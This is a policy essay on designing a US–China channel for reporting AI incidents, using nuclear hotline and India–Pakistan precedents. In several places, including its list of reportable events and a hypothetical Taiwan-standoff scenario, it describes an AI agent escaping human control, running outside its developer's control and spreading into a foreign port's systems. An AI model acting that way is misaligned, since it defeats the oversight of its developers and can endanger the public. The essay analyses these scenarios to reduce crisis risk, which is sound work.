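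China neither cancelled the meeting between Trump and Xi nor shortened it to a handshake, and both men spoke warmly in public (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks. The meeting also went ahead despite a scandal over the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a woman whom American security services suspected of spying for China. Bessent said the scandal never came up.

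China had reasons to go ahead that were unrelated to AI safety. It was hosting leaders from around the Pacific, and a quarrel with the most important guest would have spoiled the occasion. The restrictions may also have hurt China less than they seemed to. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy with a licence. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute had explained in May that Beijing itself had slowed such purchases because it feared depending on American technology.

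The chip dispute shows only that the two governments can discuss AI while fighting over who gets to build it. A military crisis would test whether they could admit an embarrassing failure, and believe such an admission, under time pressure. In Shenzhen, the two presidents had to decide only whether to meet as planned, and nobody thought that waiting a day might mean losing a war. After a collision near Taiwan, an official might have an hour to decide whether to admit that an American or Chinese AI agent had escaped human control, and a general on the other side might have less time to decide whether to believe it.

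Analysts disagree about how much more strain from export controls and public accusations the dialogue can withstand. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, who thinks publicly portraying China's AI progress as illicit will make technical safety talks "harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, would keep export controls out of the talks.

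Mallaby's bargain could produce a more ambitious agreement, but it would also give each side a new way to break it. If China promised safety measures in return for chips, new American chip restrictions would release China from its promise. The approach MacCarthy and Schonander prefer is safer in a crisis, but the two governments have only partly adopted it, since they held their first AI round inside the trade talks. If the truce collapses in January, the officials responsible for discussing AI accidents may also be the ones announcing tariffs.

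### Useful or hollow

Supporters of the arrangement mostly see it as a beginning. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that the attention to working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That goal is reasonable because the relationship depends so heavily on two men. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Working-level contacts would help most when one of them is no longer in charge, though such contacts did not save the Geneva talks.

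Lee argues that China now has its own reasons to take part. Officials in Beijing first suspected that Anthropic's Mythos was American hype, but she thinks it then made them worry that American companies could build powerful hacking systems, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. She says this gives China "a real incentive" to support common practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. If she is right, the Chinese officials who considered runaway AI an academic concern in 2024 would take an alert more seriously today. But the same fear could make them quicker to assume that a stray American AI agent was an attack.

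Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) make the more self-interested argument that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may win support for the dialogue in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they conclude that the United States attends mainly to learn China's weaknesses, they have good reason to send delegates who say very little.

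Critics doubt that two governments racing each other will agree on anything that slows them down. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump had told reporters that September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators believe Washington sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway, and the November chip rules will not have changed their minds.

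Kreps's objection is a strong argument against expecting the dialogue to limit what either country builds. It is weaker against the incident channel, because neither side has to slow its AI development to report an accident. But the governments have announced the channel without saying who will receive the reports. They could settle that in a few weeks without giving up any advantage in the AI race, so if the details are still missing after several more meetings, competition will not be a good reason for the delay.

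## How an AI agreement could be built to withstand escalation

In November 2026 the US–China channel for AI incidents was still a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), so officials could still decide how it would work. The older agreements are relevant to eight of their choices about what officials report, who answers, and which duties continue when relations collapse. A good design can help an honest government send a warning sooner and remove some of its reasons for staying silent, but no design can make a government call a rival it would rather keep uncertain.

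### What to report and how to word it

A promise to report "serious incidents" leaves officials to decide, in the middle of a standoff, what is serious. Soviet leaders had that kind of discretion in 1983 and kept quiet about their false missile alarm. A short list of reportable events would leave less to argue about, provided a duty officer could recognise each event without knowing its cause. It might have four entries:

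- An AI system has disrupted a port, power grid, hospital or payment network in the other country.
- An AI system has entered a network that the other country's armed forces use.
- A copy of a model is running in the other country outside its developer's control.
- Someone has stolen a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks.

The 1988 agreement on missile launches supports this approach. Russia and the United States still send those notices, and neither has to judge whether a launch matters. The drawback is that a list can go out of date. The India–Pakistan rule on missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, and the two governments have never added cruise missiles. An AI list would go out of date faster, and the two sides could quarrel over every revision. A rival would also learn something from each notice about what the sender's models can do.

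Elmgren and Koh propose a looser test, which would count an event as an incident if an AI system endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". That would keep trivial cases like the false murder tip off the line, but officials could still disagree about what "large-scale" means. Elmgren and Koh also exclude hostile acts by states, but in the first hours nobody may know whether a state was responsible. The duty to report should therefore depend on what happened, not on who intended it.

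A promise that depends on intent is especially weak. ChinaTalk notes that in 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement was short-lived. Listing physical effects would also avoid a dispute over what counts as harm. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to party rule as well as to international security, so a Chinese official might count a chatbot spreading banned political claims as a serious incident.

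Officers can report a listed event faster on a fixed form. They could enter when the event began, which systems it affected, whether the AI agent is still running, how to stop it and when they will send the next update. The governments would agree on the wording in both languages beforehand, so nobody would have to translate improvised sentences. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a suggestion that could be added to the form as a box, where the sender would mark an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. India could have used the third option in 2022 to warn Pakistan about its stray missile before knowing the cause.

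American and Russian officers exchanged thousands of short, formatted messages under New START. A standard format does not guarantee that the right people will read a message. Norway gave correct notice of a rocket launch in 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. Forms also work badly for events their drafters did not imagine, so they need space for free text. Al-Sayed thinks drafting the forms would also be useful because it would make the governments start thinking about technical and organisational questions they might otherwise leave open.

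Each form could also include a standard sentence saying that the sender admits no fault. Civil aviation has a similar rule, under which governments investigate accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame or liability. The hotline cases support including this sentence, since officials used hotlines promptly when nobody had to accept blame. The 2001 collision near Hainan is evidence against it, because China wanted an apology, and a form that ruled one out might have made matters worse.

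No-fault reports could also protect careless companies. Al-Sayed warns that a channel between governments can obscure failures that a developer is responsible for. The two governments could reduce this problem by barring the reports as evidence in court while letting victims sue on other evidence.

### Who answers and how they practise

A centre with a diplomat and an engineer always on duty would need about ten people in each capital. Each post must be filled 168 hours a week, which takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. Governments can easily afford that, but they may find it harder to give these people authority to act.

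In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) think this lack of authority helps explain why China leaves crisis calls unanswered. Junior Chinese officials who dealt directly with a foreign government could face charges of foreign influence. Nobody wants to respond until the top leaders have settled on an answer, which may take days. After the Hainan collision, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador's call. Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's idea of a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived without speaking for China.

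Leaders could go further and authorise duty officers in advance to ask questions, send a listed notice marked "under investigation" and wake a named commander. The leaders would then lose some control over the first message to a rival. Authorising officers would not help if the leaders themselves did not want to talk, as when Pakistan rebuffed India's call on 7 May 2025.

The existing US–China communication lines are badly suited to AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice and that the current channels lack people who could judge a technical report. They suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, its lead AI regulator. These offices would first have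 to be given that role. Asia Society lists nine American bodies that could contribute and finds that none is clearly responsible even for evaluating models.

Both sides should also use the channel when nothing is wrong. Weekly calls helped the Indian and Pakistani generals arrange the ceasefire of May 2025, but apparently did not lead to a warning about the stray missile in 2022. A monthly test call checks the equipment and the officers at each end, but not whether bad news reaches those officers. In OpenAI's Australian case, for example, most of the delay came before the company sent its email.

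A more useful drill would plant an invented fault in a developer's records and measure how long news of it took to reach the other capital. The drill would take up engineers' time and might show a rival how slow the system is. Routine traffic could also include fixes for flaws in open-source software that both countries use. Former American officials in ChinaTalk's poll rated this the only promising topic besides nuclear risk. But when one government reports a flaw, the other could exploit it before everyone has fixed it.

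### Keeping the channel open when relations collapse

A government can drop an AI channel more easily if trade officials run it and leaders discuss it only at summits. A separate office that meets on fixed dates would give the government fewer occasions to drop it. ChinaTalk proposes keeping export controls in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. The American–Soviet naval reviews support this kind of separation, since the admirals still met after the invasion of Afghanistan and cancelled only the entertainment. But separation from trade did not protect the nuclear talks that China suspended in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Separation could also weaken the channel's political support, because Bessent pressed for it as part of his trade negotiations and a technical office might have nobody as senior to defend it.

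Changes of government are another danger. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed in January 2025. Freeman and McFarland suggest a nonpartisan American coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay in place from one administration to the next, though a new president might not listen to an official he did not choose. They also recall that American and Chinese officials held regular talks from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, even though President Dwight Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons as many as eight times, by some counts. The talks may have been little more than shouting matches, but their profile was low enough that neither side gained much by cancelling them.

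The two governments could also agree on a few duties that would continue if either suspended everything else, such as staffing the line, acknowledging messages and reporting the listed incidents. These duties could have their own agreement. Russia's launch notices have one and outlasted New START, whereas India's river readings were part of the water treaty and stopped with the rest of it. But separating the basic duties would also make it safer for a government to suspend the rest of the AI relationship, so it might do so more readily.

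A notice period for withdrawal would help a little by keeping the agreement in force, though officers could still stop answering the other side. A ninety-day period would have outlasted the crises of October 1973 and May 2025, but not the India–Pakistan standoff that began in December 2001.

The last feature is a third party that passes on messages when the line is down or nobody answers. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Washington and Tehran communicated through the Swiss embassy. Unofficial contacts can help too. Freeman and McFarland say that American and Chinese experts who met privately told the Pentagon in 2020 that China feared an attack, which helped General Milley reassure his counterpart. But Beijing is wary of intermediaries over Taiwan, and a go-between adds delay and another place where secrets can leak. A third government might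 therefore be more acceptable if it only relayed written messages and offered no opinion.

### Where the published proposals differ

Several groups have proposed parts of this design, but they disagree about who should run it and how much it should cover.

| Proposal | Main elements | Likely weakness in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk and incident dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | Shared definitions, routine exchanges, notification procedures and reviews after incidents | The maritime talks it copies were slow in 2001 and stopped in 2022 |
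| Incident channel (Elmgren and Koh) | Voluntary technical notices between civilian agencies, with no attribution | Warnings may not reach commanders |
| Military hotline and red lines (Jiang) | Warnings about AI operations; no autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems | China has left military calls unanswered |
| Risk reduction centre (Al-Sayed's account) | Short messages over a line staffed at all hours | Companies hold the facts |

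Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue, introduced in phases, with a coordinating group and subgroups for military and civilian matters. The groups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. This forum would be well suited to writing definitions and reviewing accidents, but the first hour of a crisis needs a separate line. The dialogue would therefore work best alongside the incident channel that Elmgren also helped to propose.

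Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* contains the American and Chinese experts' proposals of September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the term for different amounts of autonomy. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen promise show why a shared definition would be useful. The proposed limits would be difficult to check, because a rival cannot see whether a human started a cyberattack.

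Jiang wants a military hotline because automated cyber defences could respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies. The American nuclear risk reduction centre offers a compromise, with a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest that an AI version have a technical deputy instead of the officer. During a standoff the centre would need both a technical deputy to explain faults and an officer who can reach military commanders more quickly.

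The proposals also differ on timing. Al-Sayed calls a risk reduction centre for AI pointless unless governments regulate AI companies and hold them accountable, since some hacking incidents became known only when companies reported them. Elmgren and Koh accept that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped but would start anyway, because waiting for better systems could take too long. Al-Sayed is right that a government cannot report what its companies have not told it. But a channel could still be useful before new laws exist if the victim's government can use it to ask questions, since the other government can then telephone the company.

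Brookings published a much more modest proposal for a technical exchange without concessions, to which each government would send senior officials paired with technical experts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would monitor every large group of AI chips, and each country could also check compliance by its own means.

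A limit that low would leave little time to respond if a host expelled the inspectors. The 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, which needed about 290 days to reach a cap of 10²⁷ operations, would reach this one in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

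### Proposals for India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan already have a military hotline that officers use every week, so experts there mostly want to extend existing arrangements to cover AI. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) collects proposals from meetings that Indian and Pakistani specialists held in Manama and Istanbul shortly before the fighting of May 2025. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026), written after the fighting, makes similar suggestions.

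The easiest step would be for India and Pakistan to each declare that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. Neither supports letting a machine decide, and separate declarations would need no negotiation, though they would change little. A ban on fully autonomous weapons in the region, which Repussard and colleagues also list, would demand far more. Pakistan wants legally binding international limits on such weapons, while India resists categorical bans and prefers flexible norms. Pakistan has fewer resources for military AI, so India would probably give up more under a ban.

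Notices of AI accidents could be more useful. Khan proposes a dedicated channel for drones that cross the border, with procedures for finding out whose they are. Repussard and colleagues suggest using the generals' hotline to discuss concerns about AI, including its role in nuclear decisions. Five months after Khan wrote, General Chauhan's account of a stray drone in the Kirana Hills gave both countries a reason to adopt Khan's idea. But a warning about that drone would have revealed a failure during an air campaign.

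Khan also wants automated air defences to pause for a second confirmation before they expand their targets during an unclear alert. Each side could adopt this rule alone, but neither could see whether the other was following it, and a commander under attack would be tempted to switch off the pause. The BrahMos missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, which would have left little time for a second check.

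The most ambitious proposal would extend the 1988 non-attack agreement to cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Both countries have reason to fear such attacks, but a network has no coordinates to list, and describing it would help an attacker. Spying on a command network can also look like preparing to disable it. Akhtar and Neog, two of the four specialists who wrote up the Istanbul proposals, had warned a year earlier that additions could make the 1988 agreement too cumbersome. A separate promise on cyberattacks would not put the older agreement at risk. Khan would accept an informal understanding.

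Worst-case thinking makes it harder to build an agreement that withstands escalation. In a survey by Repussard and colleagues, respondents tended to view a technology more favourably if their own country was developing it than if the rival was ahead. An Indian official may therefore see an Indian AI surveillance system as defensive, while a Pakistani official may see it as a way to find and destroy Pakistan's missiles.

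Outside monitoring could in principle settle some factual disputes. In *Cooperative Technology Solutions for India-Pakistan Leveraging Structured Confidence Building Measures*, Caskey, Hollis and colleagues (2025) suggest placing sensors in contested areas such as Kashmir and sending the data to India, Pakistan and the United States. They wrote for Sandia National Laboratories, which would help provide the technology. They concede that unreliable data could cause misunderstandings and that both governments might think the sensors infringe their sovereignty. India's insistence that it arranged the 2025 ceasefire directly with Pakistan suggests that it would object to an American role.

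### A port stops during a Taiwan standoff

A hypothetical crisis can show how the design features would work together. Suppose an American and a Chinese destroyer have collided east of Taiwan. Three days later, both fleets are at sea, and China is moving troops through Xiamen, a port across the strait. At 2 a.m., the port's cranes stop. An AI agent that an American company built to find software flaws has spread there through a program that the port also uses, but neither the company nor the US government knows this.

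Chinese investigators could infer little about anyone's intentions from the damage. Sulmeyer (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their own cyber operations. A port shutdown could be an accident, a limited attack or part of a larger attack that went wrong.

| Hours after the stoppage | With only a phone line | With the fuller design |
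|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investigators trace the commands to rented servers in Virginia. No duty officer may call Washington. | China's duty officer sends the times and network addresses to Washington, which acknowledges them within minutes. |
| 2 | The company's engineers notice something odd and call a lawyer. | The American duty engineer reaches the server owner, who identifies the company. |
| 3 | The company debates whether to tell its government. | Washington reports an unauthorised agent, still running and under investigation. Beijing acknowledges the notice. |
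| 5 | Chinese generals advise their leaders to treat the stoppage as the start of an attack. | The company provides a stop command. Port engineers try it on one crane, and it works. |
| 7 | Washington learns of the agent. Officials debate whether a call would look like a confession. | Most cranes are running. China's leaders meet and hear the test results. |
| 10 | An American official calls, but nobody in Beijing has permission to answer. | The two centres exchange lists of other systems the agent may have reached. |

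If Washington asked for a call on the existing defence link at hour 7, the 48-hour notice rule would delay it until hour 55.

China's question in the first hour accounts for most of the time saved, because the company learns from it where to search. A faster telephone would have saved much less, since nobody in Washington had anything to report at hour 1.

The better outcome depends on several people doing things they might refuse to do. China's duty officer has to ask before the leadership has decided what to say. Freeman and McFarland describe Chinese experts who see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. Leaders who shared that view might prefer to accuse the United States publicly. Port engineers also have to run a command from a rival during a military standoff. They could test it first on a machine disconnected from the network, but that would take longer.

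American officials would face a harder choice. Restarting the port would help China move troops that might be preparing to invade Taiwan, so some of the president's advisers would want to withhold the stop command, even though the stoppage was an accident. Withholding it would turn the accident into something close to an attack. The agreement could require each side to share any stop command it knows for a civilian system, but the port of Xiamen would be serving both civilian and military purposes that night. Negotiators would need to settle in advance whether the duty applied to sites with both uses.

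### When the alert is a lie

Now suppose the US government stopped the port on purpose and reports an accident to delay China's response. Chinese officials can only ask how much more likely an honest government would be to send the same message. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the answer:

**odds of an accident after the message = odds before it × (chance that an honest government sends it ÷ chance that an attacker sends it)**

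Suppose Chinese officials at first think there is a 40% chance of an accident and a 60% chance of an attack. They expect an honest government to call and say it was an accident in 90% of accidents, and an attacker to make the same call in 60% of attacks. After a call, the odds of an accident against an attack are 40 × 0.9 to 60 × 0.6, or 36 to 36, so the call raises the chance of an accident only from 40% to 50%.

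A working stop command is more persuasive because an attacker who provides one gives up the attack.

| What China receives | Likelihood after an accident | Likelihood during an attack | Resulting chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that says it was an accident | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| A working stop command | 80% | 10% | 84% |
| No working stop command | 20% | 90% | 13% |

The figures are invented, but the last row shows a danger in any reporting duty. Once Chinese officials expect a stop command, an honest government will look like an attacker if none arrives. The company may not have found the fault in the first hours. The agreement should let a government say that it is still investigating, and the recipient should not treat a missing command as proof of an attack until the company has had time to search.

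A determined attacker could also defeat the test. It might need the port closed for only five hours and provide the stop command after six, or restart the cranes while another agent spread through the railways. If China later discovered the lie, it would have little reason to believe another American notice. That risk would deter a government that expected to need the channel again, but not one that expected war within hours. Chinese commanders should therefore delay retaliation while the engineers test the command, but keep their defences ready.
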